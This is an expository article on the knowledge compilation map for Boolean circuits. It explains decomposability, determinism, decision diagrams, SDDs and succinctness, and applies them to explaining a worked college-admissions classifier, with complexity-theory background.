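# The knowledge compilation map for Boolean circuits and its use in explaining machine-learning classifiers

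## Boolean classifiers, circuits and the cost of asking questions about them

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "ill" or "healthy" for a set of test results. Many classifiers are built by machine learning, and their numerical weights and probabilities seldom make clear why a given case was classified as it was. Knowledge compilation, a technique from logic and artificial intelligence, is one way to find out. It rewrites the function that a classifier computes as a logical circuit of restricted shape. The rewriting is done once and sometimes takes a lot of computation, but with a circuit of the right shape, many questions that could otherwise take astronomically long can be answered quickly. The knowledge compilation map is a catalogue of which shapes make which questions easy and how large the circuits must grow.

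A classifier is a function, however it works internally. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a model that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. This model is equivalent to a table with eight rows, one for each combination of results, and a yes or no in each row. We can explain its answers using the table, or a logical formula that agrees with it on every row, without the probabilities. This can also work with numerical features. If a decision tree only checks whether a patient's age is below 18 or below 40, then age is in effect a feature with three values.

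### An admissions classifier

In the simplest case, a classifier has two classes and features that are each true or false. Such a classifier is a Boolean function, which takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. An instance assigns a value to every feature, and the output on it is the decision, positive if 1 and negative if 0.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a college admissions classifier with four features. E means that the applicant passed the entrance exam, F that this is a first application, G that the applicant has a good grade average (GPA), and W that the applicant has work experience. The classifier admits an applicant exactly when

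E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

is true, where ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". An applicant must pass the exam and must also have applied before, have good grades or have worked. Of the sixteen possible applicants, seven get in.

Greg, one of the seven, passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has work experience, so his instance is E, ¬F, ¬G, W. Each feature value in an instance, such as Greg's ¬F, is called a characteristic of that instance.

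### Literals, terms and circuits

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as W or ¬F. A term joins literals with "and", as in E ∧ W, and never contains both a variable and its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", as in ¬F ∨ G ∨ W.

Terms matter here because a term picks out a group of instances: E ∧ W covers everyone who passed the exam and has worked. If a function is 1 on every instance that a term covers, the term is an implicant of the function. E ∧ ¬F ∧ G is an implicant of the admissions function, but a wasteful one, because E ∧ ¬F is already enough. An implicant from which one cannot drop any literal without losing that guarantee is a prime implicant. The admissions function has three of them:

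E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G, E ∧ W.

Its negation, which is 1 on the rejected applicants, has two prime implicants, ¬E and F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W. Greg's characteristics include the first and third prime implicants for admission. Prime implicants that match an instance in this way are called sufficient reasons, and they will serve as the basic kind of explanation.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. The admissions rule as written above is a CNF with two clauses, the first of which is just E. Joining the rule's three prime implicants with "or" gives a DNF for the same function.

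Circuits are more general than either. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), which introduced the map, takes circuits in negation normal form, or NNF, as its widest class. An NNF circuit has variables, negated variables and the constants true and false as inputs, and combines them into a single output using only and-gates and or-gates. Allowing negation only at the inputs doesn't limit which functions these circuits can express, because any negation can be pushed down to the inputs by rewriting ¬(A ∧ B) as ¬A ∨ ¬B and ¬(A ∨ B) as ¬A ∧ ¬B. The size of a circuit is its number of wires. Drawn as a circuit, the CNF of the admissions rule has five wires and the DNF has nine.

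Circuits can be far smaller than flat formulas because they can nest gates and because one gate can feed several others. Darwiche and Marquis illustrate NNF with the parity function on four variables, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Their circuit has 30 wires, and the smallest DNF would have 40. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms in the DNF, since every term has to mention all the variables, but adds only about a dozen wires to a circuit that reuses its gates. At twenty variables, the DNF has 524,288 terms and the circuit has fewer than 240 wires.

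Conditioning a circuit means fixing some of its variables to given values. To condition the admissions rule on E and W, we replace both variables with the constant 1. This gives 1 ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ 1), which simplifies to 1. Conditioning on E alone leaves ¬F ∨ G ∨ W, the rule for people who passed the exam. Conditioning takes one pass over the circuit and never makes it larger.

### What it takes to settle a case

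Suppose someone tells Greg that the college admitted him because he passed the exam and has work experience. Read strictly, this means that E and W guaranteed his admission, whatever his grades and whether or not he had applied before. F and G have four possible combinations of values, and the claim is true if the function is 1 on all four. Equivalently, the formula left after conditioning on E and W must be valid, meaning true under every assignment.

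Four cases are easy to check by hand, but fixing 10 features of a 60-feature classifier leaves 2^50 completions, about 10^15. A cleverer method may avoid listing them all, but nobody knows one that is fast for every formula. There is reason to doubt that one exists, because a fast method for checking explanations could also quickly test whether a formula is valid, a standard hard problem in computer science. To test any formula, we can treat it as a classifier and evaluate it on one instance. If the output is 0, the formula is not valid. If the output is 1, we check whether the empty set of characteristics settles that decision, which happens exactly when the formula outputs 1 on every instance and is therefore valid.

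The difficulty of a question depends heavily on how the function is written. In a CNF, the check for Greg is trivial because E makes the first clause true and W makes the second true, which leaves no clauses. To show that some characteristics settle a rejection, one has to show that the CNF remaining after they are fixed can never be true. Deciding whether a CNF can be true is the satisfiability problem, the classic hard problem of the field. With a DNF, rejections are easy to certify and admissions are hard. Converting one form to the other doesn't always help, because the result can be exponentially larger. For example, the CNF (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ) has no DNF with fewer than 2ⁿ terms.

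### What "hard unless" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true is such a proof. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Validity is in coNP because one assignment that makes the formula false proves that it is not valid. Checking the claim about Greg is also in coNP, because a single rejected applicant with E and W would disprove it.

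The polynomial hierarchy adds levels above NP and coNP by alternating "there is" and "for all". A second-level question, for example, is whether there is a set of at most five characteristics such that the decision stays the same for every way of filling in the rest. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP, such as counting the assignments that make a formula true. The admissions rule has seven such assignments. Counting is at least as hard as any problem in the hierarchy, because the whole hierarchy reduces to #P by Toda's theorem, which Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

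Nobody has proved that these classes differ from P. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so theorists say it has no such algorithm "unless P = NP". Other results hold "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses", meaning that all its levels from some point upwards are the same. Assuming that the hierarchy does not collapse is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would collapse it. The map of Darwiche and Marquis contains both kinds of result, along with others proved without any such assumption. All of them concern the worst case. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could hold even if satisfiability solvers work well on the inputs people care about.

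P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% that autumn, then raised it a point when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. That theorem does not carry over to Boolean circuits, and it is still unknown whether every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm.

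His earlier loss of confidence came from the fall of two bolder assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNFs with three literals in each clause. Under ETH there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on n variables. The strong version, SETH, holds that as clauses get longer one can do essentially no better than trying all $2^n$ assignments. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both, and Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted ETH independently. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

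$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for any fixed clause length, and it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any.

This running time is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so hardness results that rest on P ≠ NP or on the polynomial hierarchy not collapsing still stand. Results that rest on ETH or SETH have lost their support. Fortnow notes that they may still be true, but someone would have to prove them another way. The refutation also doesn't make anything faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers any input that could fit in a computer. So when a paper on explanations calls a task intractable, the first thing to check is which assumption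 the claim rests on.

### Paying once

Knowledge compilation moves the hard work of answering questions about a function to an earlier stage but does not eliminate it. In the offline phase, a compiler translates the function into a target language, a class of circuits whose structure makes certain questions easy. In the online phase, algorithms answer those questions in time polynomial in the size of the compiled circuit. Darwiche and Marquis describe the aim as doing as much of the work as possible in the offline phase and spreading the time it takes over all the later questions. For example, a compilation that takes an hour and saves a second per question breaks even after 3,600 questions.

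Compilation suits classifiers well because the function stays fixed after training while new instances keep arriving. A single explanation may also take many validity tests, since one has to check for each characteristic whether the decision would hold without it. An organisation that must explain ten thousand decisions will therefore run far more than ten thousand queries on the same function.

Knowledge compilation is older than its use on machine learning. Darwiche and Marquis trace it from Reiter and de Kleer in 1987 through several papers in the 1990s, including Selman and Kautz (1996) and Cadoli and Donini (1997). These researchers worked with logical theories, such as a set of facts and rules about a device, and mostly wanted to know whether a given clause follows from the theory. This question, called clausal entailment, can be answered by conditioning the theory and testing satisfiability,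 because a clause follows exactly when setting all its literals to false makes the theory unsatisfiable. The compiled forms of that period were mostly variations on CNF and DNF. Darwiche and Marquis widened the choice to nested circuits, and they count a class of circuits as a target language only if it permits clausal entailment in polynomial time. They argue that a fast satisfiability test alone is not enough, because nobody would compile a theory to ask one question once.

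The same early work also showed that no method can turn every formula into a circuit, or any other data structure, of polynomial size on which clausal entailment takes polynomial time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The proof starts with every possible three-literal clause over n variables, which for ten variables makes 960. One large formula combines these clauses, each with its own extra variable as a switch, so that a clause applies only if its switch is on. Any 3-SAT problem on n variables can then be solved by turning on the switches for its clauses and checking whether the formula can still be true. If the formula had a polynomial-size compiled version on which clausal entailment took polynomial time, that version could be used to solve every 3-SAT problem on n variables in polynomial time. Having one such version for each n would put NP inside the class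 P/poly, and Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that the hierarchy would then collapse.

The argument applies however long the compiler runs, so the limiting factor is circuit size: some functions have no small circuit that answers such questions quickly. This is a worst-case result, and a particular function may still have one. The admissions rule has tiny circuits on which every question raised so far is easy. Whether a larger classifier does too depends on the function and on how much the target language restricts the shape of its circuits.

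## Circuit properties that make questions easy: decomposability, determinism and decision

A general NNF circuit is no easier to query than a CNF, because every CNF is an NNF circuit. Darwiche and Marquis obtain their target languages by putting conditions on the gates, and each condition makes some simple calculation correct. Most of these calculations work from the bottom up. They assign a number to every literal and constant, then compute each gate's number from those of its inputs until they reach the output. Such a calculation reads each wire once, so it takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

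The definitions have lasted, and *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (Meng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) still calls the 2002 map the standard reference for placing compiled languages.

### Decomposability and the satisfiability test

Vars(C) is the set of variables that occur at or below a gate C. An and-gate with inputs C₁, …, Cₖ is decomposable if Vars(Cᵢ) and Vars(Cⱼ) share no variable whenever i ≠ j. A circuit is decomposable if all its and-gates are, and the decomposable NNF circuits form the language DNNF. The admissions rule E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) is in DNNF, since its only and-gate joins E to a clause that doesn't contain E. Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* gives (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) as a formula that is not in DNNF, because A occurs on both sides of the and-gate.

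A DNNF circuit is satisfiable if some assignment to its variables makes it output 1. The test for this gives every literal and the constant true the value 1, and the constant false the value 0. An or-gate gets 1 if at least one of its inputs has 1, and an and-gate gets 1 if all of its inputs do. The circuit is satisfiable exactly when its output gets 1.

The rule for or-gates is correct in any circuit, because an assignment that makes one input true makes the gate true. The rule for and-gates needs decomposability. If each input of an and-gate is satisfiable by itself and the inputs share no variables, their satisfying assignments can be combined into one that makes the gate true. If the inputs share a variable, one may be true only when that variable is 1 and another only when it is 0. In the smallest example, X ∧ ¬X, both literals get the number 1, so the and-gate also gets 1 and the test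 wrongly reports that the formula is satisfiable.

When a circuit is not decomposable, the satisfiability test can wrongly output 1 but never wrongly outputs 0, because an and-gate with an unsatisfiable input is itself unsatisfiable. For example, the test correctly outputs 1 on (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C), but it still outputs 1 when B and C are fixed to 0, which reduces the formula to the unsatisfiable A ∧ ¬A.

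Conditioning never adds variables to a circuit, so a decomposable circuit stays decomposable however many features we fix. The satisfiability test therefore also shows whether certain feature values guarantee rejection. Fixing E to 0 in the admissions rule gives the and-gate a 0 input, so nobody who failed the exam is admitted, whatever the other three features are. We can also use the test to list every admitted instance. We fix the first variable to 1 and then to 0, keep each case that passes the test, and repeat with the next variable. Every case we keep leads to at least one admitted instance, so listing m instances over n variables takes on the order of mn tests.

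Splitting on the variables its conjuncts share can make a formula decomposable. In (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C), setting A to 1 leaves C and setting A to 0 leaves B, so the formula is equivalent to (A ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which is decomposable. Conjoining two formulas that share k variables can require up to 2ᵏ cases, which is one way compiled circuits become large.

Decomposability does not make validity easy to test, and showing that some characteristics settle an admission decision requires testing validity. An or-gate can be valid when none of its inputs is, as in X ∨ ¬X, so checking each input separately is not enough. A polynomial-time test for all of DNNF is unlikely to exist, because every DNF is decomposable and testing a DNF for validity is coNP-hard.

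### Determinism and counting

An or-gate is deterministic if no assignment makes two of its inputs true. The gate in (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) is deterministic because its first input requires A to be true and its second requires A to be false. The gate in (A ∧ B) ∨ C is not, since both inputs are true when A, B and C are all true. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic belongs to d-DNNF.

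The DNF made of the three prime implicants for admission, (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ W), is not deterministic. Greg satisfies two of its terms. The same rule does have a deterministic form:

E ∧ [¬F ∨ (F ∧ (G ∨ (¬G ∧ W)))]

In this form, grades matter only for first-time applicants, and work experience only for those among them without good grades. The two inputs of the outer or-gate require opposite values of F, and those of the inner one require opposite values of G, so the circuit is deterministic. It is also decomposable, because the and-gates separate E from the other three variables, F from G and W, and G from W.

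We can count the satisfying assignments of such a circuit by computing, for each gate, the number of assignments to its own variables that make it true. This number is 1 for a literal. At an and-gate we multiply the inputs' counts, because any assignment that satisfies one input can be combined with any assignment that satisfies another. At an or-gate we add the inputs' counts, because no assignment satisfies two inputs, so none is counted twice.

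This gives the wrong answer when applied directly to the circuit above. G and ¬G ∧ W each have a count of 1, so the inner or-gate has 2, and so does its conjunction with F. Adding 1 for ¬F makes 3, and multiplying by 1 for E leaves 3, but the classifier admits seven kinds of applicant. The mistake occurs at the or-gates, which add counts over different sets of variables. For example, ¬F counts as one assignment to F, but it covers four assignments to F, G and W.

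A circuit is smooth if all the inputs of each or-gate mention the same variables. To smooth a circuit, take each input that lacks some variable X and join it by "and" to X ∨ ¬X, which is always true. This leaves the function as it was, and the circuit stays decomposable and deterministic. The admissions circuit becomes

E ∧ [(¬F ∧ (G ∨ ¬G) ∧ (W ∨ ¬W)) ∨ (F ∧ ((G ∧ (W ∨ ¬W)) ∨ (¬G ∧ W)))]

and the count now comes out right:

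| Part of the circuit | Count |
|---|---|
| G ∨ ¬G, and likewise W ∨ ¬W | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| G ∧ (W ∨ ¬W) | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| ¬G ∧ W | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Inner or-gate | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| F ∧ inner or-gate | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| ¬F ∧ (G ∨ ¬G) ∧ (W ∨ ¬W) | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Outer or-gate | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| E ∧ outer or-gate | 1 × 7 = 7 |

Seven of the sixteen assignments lead to admission, four for people who have applied before and three for first-time applicants. If the circuit left out any features, we would have to double the count for each one.

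The method fails without determinism. If we smooth the DNF of prime implicants and count in the same way, each of its three terms contributes 4. The total of 12 is too high because it includes Greg twice and an applicant with all the favourable characteristics three times. The method also fails without decomposability, because it gives X ∧ ¬X a count of 1 × 1 = 1 when the correct count is 0.

Exact counting is #P-complete even for DNFs, as Amarilli and Capelli (2024) recall in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory*. The Karp–Luby algorithm can still estimate a DNF's count in polynomial time, using random sampling to get within any chosen percentage of the true count with high probability. Even a rough approximation is NP-hard for CNFs, including those with no negation and at most two variables per clause.

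### Counting with some features fixed

A function of n variables is valid exactly when its count is 2ⁿ, so we can decide validity by counting. To count with some features fixed, we give 0 instead of 1 to every literal that contradicts the fixed values and run the same pass. For example, to check whether passing the exam and having work experience guaranteed Greg's admission, we set ¬E and ¬W to 0 in the smooth circuit. The inner or-gate now gets 1 + 1 = 2, the part that begins with ¬F gets 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, and the output gets 4. F and G have four combinations, so all of them lead to admission, and the exam and work experience did guarantee it. The same check on a 60-feature classifier also takes one pass, provided that we can compile the classifier into a d-DNNF of reasonable size.

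A second pass, this time downward through the circuit, gives many more counts at once. Darwiche treats the smooth circuit as a polynomial, with a variable for each literal, a sum for each or-gate and a product for each and-gate. Because the circuit is decomposable, no product contains the same literal twice, so the polynomial is linear in each variable. Its partial derivative with respect to a literal is the count we would get if that literal were true and everything else stayed the same. The downward pass computes all these derivatives together, as backpropagation computes gradients in a neural network.

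With E and W fixed for Greg, the derivatives are 4 for E and 0 for ¬E, so if we stop fixing E the count is 4 out of 8. They are 4 for W and 3 for ¬W, so if we stop fixing W the count is 7 out of 8. Both counts are below 8, so neither characteristic can be left out of the explanation. One upward and one downward pass are enough to show this, and to show that E and W together settle the decision.

If the features are independent and each has a known probability of being true, we can give the literal X its probability p and ¬X the value 1 − p. The same sums and products then give the probability that the classifier outputs yes. No smoothing is needed, because every added X ∨ ¬X would evaluate to p + (1 − p) = 1. We can therefore also count the satisfying assignments of the unsmoothed admissions circuit by giving every literal probability ½. The inner or-gate then evaluates to ½ + ¼ = ¾, the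 outer one to ½ + ⅜ = ⅞, and the output to 7/16. Multiplying by the total number of assignments, 16, gives 7 again.

Shih, Beame and colleagues point out in *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) that this shortcut requires dividing a variable's two weights by their sum. If the sum is zero, or the weights come from a number system without division, one has to smooth the circuit instead.

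The original method of smoothing adds the missing variables one at a time at every or-gate, which takes quadratic time. Shih and colleagues report that circuits compiled from probabilistic models often have millions of wires, so smoothing can be the slowest step. Joining every gate by "and" to a single always-true subcircuit that mentions all the variables is much faster and makes the circuit smooth, but the new and-gates are not decomposable, so the products are wrong.

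### Decision gates and decision diagrams

Decomposability is easy to check because it depends only on which variables occur in each subcircuit, whereas determinism depends on what the subcircuits compute. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) explains why checking determinism is coNP-complete. If any circuit C is joined by "or" to the constant true, the new gate is deterministic exactly when C is never true, so a fast check for determinism would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability.

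A decision gate avoids the problem because its form guarantees determinism. It is an or-gate of the form

(X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β)

where X is a variable and α and β are subcircuits. Its two inputs disagree about X, so they cannot both be true. A decision-DNNF is a DNNF circuit in which every or-gate is a decision gate. The deterministic admissions circuit is one, if we write ¬F as ¬F ∧ true and G as G ∧ true.

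Decision gates have a more familiar relative in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which engineers have long used to verify hardware. A BDD is a graph that starts at one node and tests a variable at each node, with one edge to follow if the value is 0 and another if it is 1. Every path ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1, which is the output. The following diagram for the admissions rule tests the variables in the order E, F, G, W:

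```
test E
├─ 0: reject
└─ 1: test F
      ├─ 0: admit
      └─ 1: test G
            ├─ 1: admit
            └─ 0: test W
                  ├─ 1: admit
                  └─ 0: reject
```

As a graph it has only two leaves, one for admission and one for rejection, and several edges lead to each. Darwiche and Hirth turn a diagram of this kind into a circuit by replacing each node with a decision gate. If the node tests X, then α is whatever follows the 1-edge and β is whatever follows the 0-edge. The result is a decision-DNNF:

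```
or
├─ and: ¬E, false
└─ and: E, or
           ├─ and: ¬F, true
           └─ and: F, or
                      ├─ and: G, true
                      └─ and: ¬G, or
                                  ├─ and: W, true
                                  └─ and: ¬W, false
```

Removing the constants from this diagram gives E ∧ [¬F ∨ (F ∧ (G ∨ (¬G ∧ W)))], which is the circuit in the counting example.

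A BDD may test the same variable more than once on a path, in which case it is deterministic but not decomposable. Determinism alone makes none of the queries on the map easy, because any CNF can be converted into a BDD of about the same size. Each clause is easy to write as a BDD, and we can conjoin two BDDs by redirecting every edge that leads to the 1-leaf of one to the root of the other. A fast satisfiability test for BDDs would therefore also give a fast test for CNFs.

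The same construction shows where the bottom-up test goes wrong. Joining the diagram for X to the diagram for ¬X produces a diagram that tests X twice, and it reaches the 1-leaf only if X is 1 at one test and 0 at the other. As a circuit this is

(X ∧ [(X ∧ false) ∨ (¬X ∧ true)]) ∨ (¬X ∧ false)

Every or-gate in the circuit is deterministic, but the satisfiability test and the counting method both give 1 because they treat the impossible path as possible.

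In a free binary decision diagram (FBDD), no path tests a variable twice. This is the same as requiring decomposability, which means that the subcircuit α in X ∧ α must not mention X. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), all paths also test their variables in the same order. A diagram that tested grades before work experience for first-time applicants and after it for everyone else would be free but not ordered. Darwiche and Marquis use the name OBDD< for diagrams that follow one particular order, because two diagrams that share an order are much easier to compare or combine.

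An and-gate in a decision-DNNF may join two large subcircuits as long as they share no variables, while an and-gate in a decision diagram only joins a literal to what follows it. For example, a decision-DNNF can represent (A ∨ B) ∧ (C ∨ D) as [A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)] ∧ [C ∨ (¬C ∧ D)], which handles the two clauses separately. An OBDD with the order A, B, C, D has to put them in sequence and test C only after it has dealt with A and B.

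The order of the tests can also make it easy to find the values of E and F that admit the most combinations of G and W. On the smooth admissions circuit, we add at the gates that test G or W, take the larger number at those that test E or F, and multiply at and-gates as usual. First-time applicants get 3 and the others get 4, so the best choice is E and ¬F, which admits all four combinations. This works because no gate that tests E or F lies below one that tests G or W. With the opposite arrangement, the calculation would pick the best E and F separately for each value of G and W, and could return a number that no single choice achieves. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes the general method. The underlying problem, E-MajSat, is to decide whether some setting of one group of variables makes the output 1 for most settings of the rest. It is complete for the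 class NP^PP, which contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

### Variable trees and sentential decision diagrams

Ordinary decomposability lets each and-gate divide its variables differently, which makes it hard to combine two circuits. If an and-gate in one circuit separates {a, b} from {c, d} and an and-gate in the other separates {a, c} from {b, d}, there is no simple way to match their parts.

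Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2008), in *New Compilation Languages Based on Structured Decomposability*, solved this by requiring all and-gates in a circuit to split their variables according to the same variable tree, or vtree. A vtree is a binary tree with one variable at each leaf and two branches at every other node. A DNNF circuit with two-input and-gates respects a vtree if, for each and-gate α ∧ β, the vtree has a node with all the variables of α in its left branch and all those of β in its right branch. Circuits that respect some vtree are called structured.

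The deterministic admissions circuit respects the tree (E, (F, (G, W))), in which each pair of brackets shows a node with its left and right branches. By contrast, the circuit

((a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ ¬d)) ∨ ((a ∧ c) ∧ (b ∧ d))

respects no variable tree at all. Both halves have an and-gate that separates a from d, and only one node in any tree has a and d in different branches. The left half needs b to be in the same branch as a at that node, and the right half needs b to be in the other one.

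If two structured circuits respect the same tree, we can conjoin them and keep the result decomposable. When both have an and-gate at the same tree node, say α₁ ∧ α₂ and β₁ ∧ β₂, their conjunction is (α₁ ∧ β₁) ∧ (α₂ ∧ β₂). The two brackets share no variables, so the algorithm can conjoin the circuits in each bracket recursively. If one circuit has an or-gate at the top, the algorithm conjoins the other circuit with each of its inputs. It stores the result for every pair of gates to avoid repeating work, so the total time is proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. Without a common tree, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for all DNNF circuits unless P = NP.

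If both circuits are deterministic, so is their conjunction. This gives a way to test whether two circuits compute the same function by counting the satisfying assignments of each circuit and of their conjunction. The functions are equal exactly when all three counts are equal. An organisation could use this test to check that a retrained classifier makes the same decision as the old one on every possible applicant, if it compiled both for the same tree.

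A variable tree also makes smoothing faster. If we list the variables in the order they appear along the bottom of the tree, the ones missing at any point in the circuit form at most two unbroken stretches of the list. The always-true parts for different stretches can then share gates. Shih and colleagues used this to smooth structured circuits in time linear in their size, apart from a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it hardly matters. In general the smoothed circuit no longer respects the tree, but this doesn't affect counting.

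A decision gate tests a single variable. In a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a gate can test a whole group of variables at once. It has the form

(p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ s₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₖ ∧ sₖ)

The subcircuits pᵢ are the primes and the sᵢ are the subs. Each gate belongs to a node of the variable tree. Its primes use variables from the node's left branch, and its subs use variables from the right. Every assignment makes exactly one prime true, and the gate takes the value of the matching sub. The primes and subs are themselves SDDs. *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017) uses literals and constants as the base case of its definition.

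The admissions rule can be written as an SDD for the tree ((E, F), (G, W)), which puts E and F on one side and G and W on the other. Three primes cover the possible values of E and F:

(¬E ∧ false) ∨ ((E ∧ ¬F) ∧ true) ∨ ((E ∧ F) ∧ (G ∨ (¬G ∧ W)))

Counting satisfying assignments with this SDD takes two multiplications. One combination of E and F goes with all four combinations of G and W, and another goes with three of them, for a total of 7. If the left branch of every node in the tree is a single variable, the primes for a node with variable X can only be X and ¬X, and the SDD is an OBDD in different notation.

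### Flat forms and where each language fits

The older target languages are flat, with at most two layers of gates. A DNF is decomposable because a term never contains the same variable twice, so the satisfiability test works on it. The language IP consists of the DNFs whose terms are exactly the prime implicants of a function. For the admissions rule, this is the three-term DNF on which the counting method failed. A DNF in the language MODS lists every satisfying assignment in full, which takes seven terms of four literals each for the admissions rule. Darwiche and Marquis define MODS as the DNFs that are both deterministic and smooth.

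Prime implicates are the clause version of prime implicants. An implicate of a function is a clause that is true whenever the function is, and it is prime if dropping any literal would stop it from being an implicate. The language PI consists of the CNFs that list all the prime implicates of the function they represent. The admissions rule as first written, E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W), is already in this form.

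The languages fit inside one another as follows.

| Language | Condition | Lies directly inside |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | and-gates are decomposable | NNF |
| d-DNNF | or-gates are also deterministic | DNNF |
| Decision-DNNF | every or-gate tests one variable | d-DNNF |
| FBDD | a decision diagram that tests no variable twice on a path | decision-DNNF |
| OBDD | all paths use the same variable order | FBDD and SDD |
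| Structured d-DNNF | and-gates follow one variable tree | d-DNNF |
| SDD | the primes of each gate cover every case exactly once | structured d-DNNF |
| DNF | an "or" of terms | DNNF |
| IP | all the prime implicants and nothing else | DNF |
| MODS | all the satisfying assignments | DNF and d-DNNF |
| PI | all the prime implicates and nothing else | CNF |

PI is the only one of these languages that lies outside DNNF. For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z) is in PI because it lists all its prime implicates, but it is not decomposable because x occurs in both clauses. PI formulas are easy to query for a different reason. A clause follows from the formula exactly when it contains one of the listed prime implicates, and the formula is unsatisfiable only if the list contains the empty clause. Counting satisfying assignments remains hard, because it is #P-complete even for CNFs with two variables in each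 clause and no negations, which are easy to convert to PI.

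## The knowledge compilation map: size, queries and transformations

Each restriction on a circuit's gates makes more questions about the circuit easy to answer but rules out some small circuits. Darwiche and Marquis mapped this trade-off by comparing more than a dozen circuit languages on how large their circuits have to be, which questions about a circuit can be answered in polynomial time, and which ways of building new circuits from old ones take polynomial time.

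### Succinctness

A language L₁ is at least as succinct as a language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every circuit of size s in L₂ has an equivalent circuit in L₁ of size at most p(s). If L₂ is not also at least as succinct as L₁, then L₁ is strictly more succinct. This definition ignores polynomial differences in size, so smooth d-DNNFs are as succinct as d-DNNFs even though smoothing adds wires.

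Succinctness requires only that a small equivalent circuit exist, and finding it may still be hard. For example, every unsatisfiable CNF is equivalent to the constant false, which is as small as a circuit can be, but a compiler can't output that constant without determining that the CNF is unsatisfiable. A positive result about succinctness therefore doesn't bound compilation time. If a negative result shows that some formulas have no small equivalent circuit in the target language, no compiler can produce one, however long it runs.

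The backbone of the map runs from the most succinct language to the least:

DNNF → d-DNNF → FBDD → OBDD → OBDD with one fixed order → MODS

Half of each comparison is easy. An OBDD already is an FBDD, for example, and one can turn a list of satisfying assignments (MODS) into a decision tree and then into a small OBDD. The other half needs a family of functions that are small in one language and large in the next. For the last step, x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₙ will do, since it has an OBDD with n decision nodes but 2ⁿ − 1 satisfying assignments to list. For the step before it, take

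(x₁ ↔ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ↔ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ↔ yₙ)

where ↔ means "has the same value as". An OBDD with the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … checks one pair at a time and stays small. If the order puts all the x's first, the diagram needs a separate node for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of their values, because each combination calls for different y's.

### Two separation arguments

The parity function of n variables has a small OBDD but only exponentially large DNFs. The OBDD's nodes only need to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so there is one decision node for the first variable and two for each later one, 2n − 1 in all. In a DNF, each term has to mention every variable, because flipping an unmentioned one would change the output while the term stayed true. Each term therefore covers only one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ satisfying assignments, so the DNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. The same argument with 0 and 1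 exchanged shows that a CNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses.

DNF can also be the more succinct language. Darwiche and Marquis cite a function of n² variables that describes whether a graph contains a certain kind of clique (a group of vertices that are all joined to one another). It has only a cubic number of prime implicants, so its DNF is small, but all its FBDDs are exponentially large. So neither language is at least as succinct as the other.

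The second argument uses the 1990s theorem about clausal entailment to show that DNNF is not at least as succinct as CNF unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Suppose every CNF had an equivalent DNNF of polynomial size. Since DNNFs allow clausal entailment in polynomial time, every CNF would have a small data structure on which clausal entailment is easy, and by the theorem the hierarchy would collapse. The same argument applies to every language inside DNNF.

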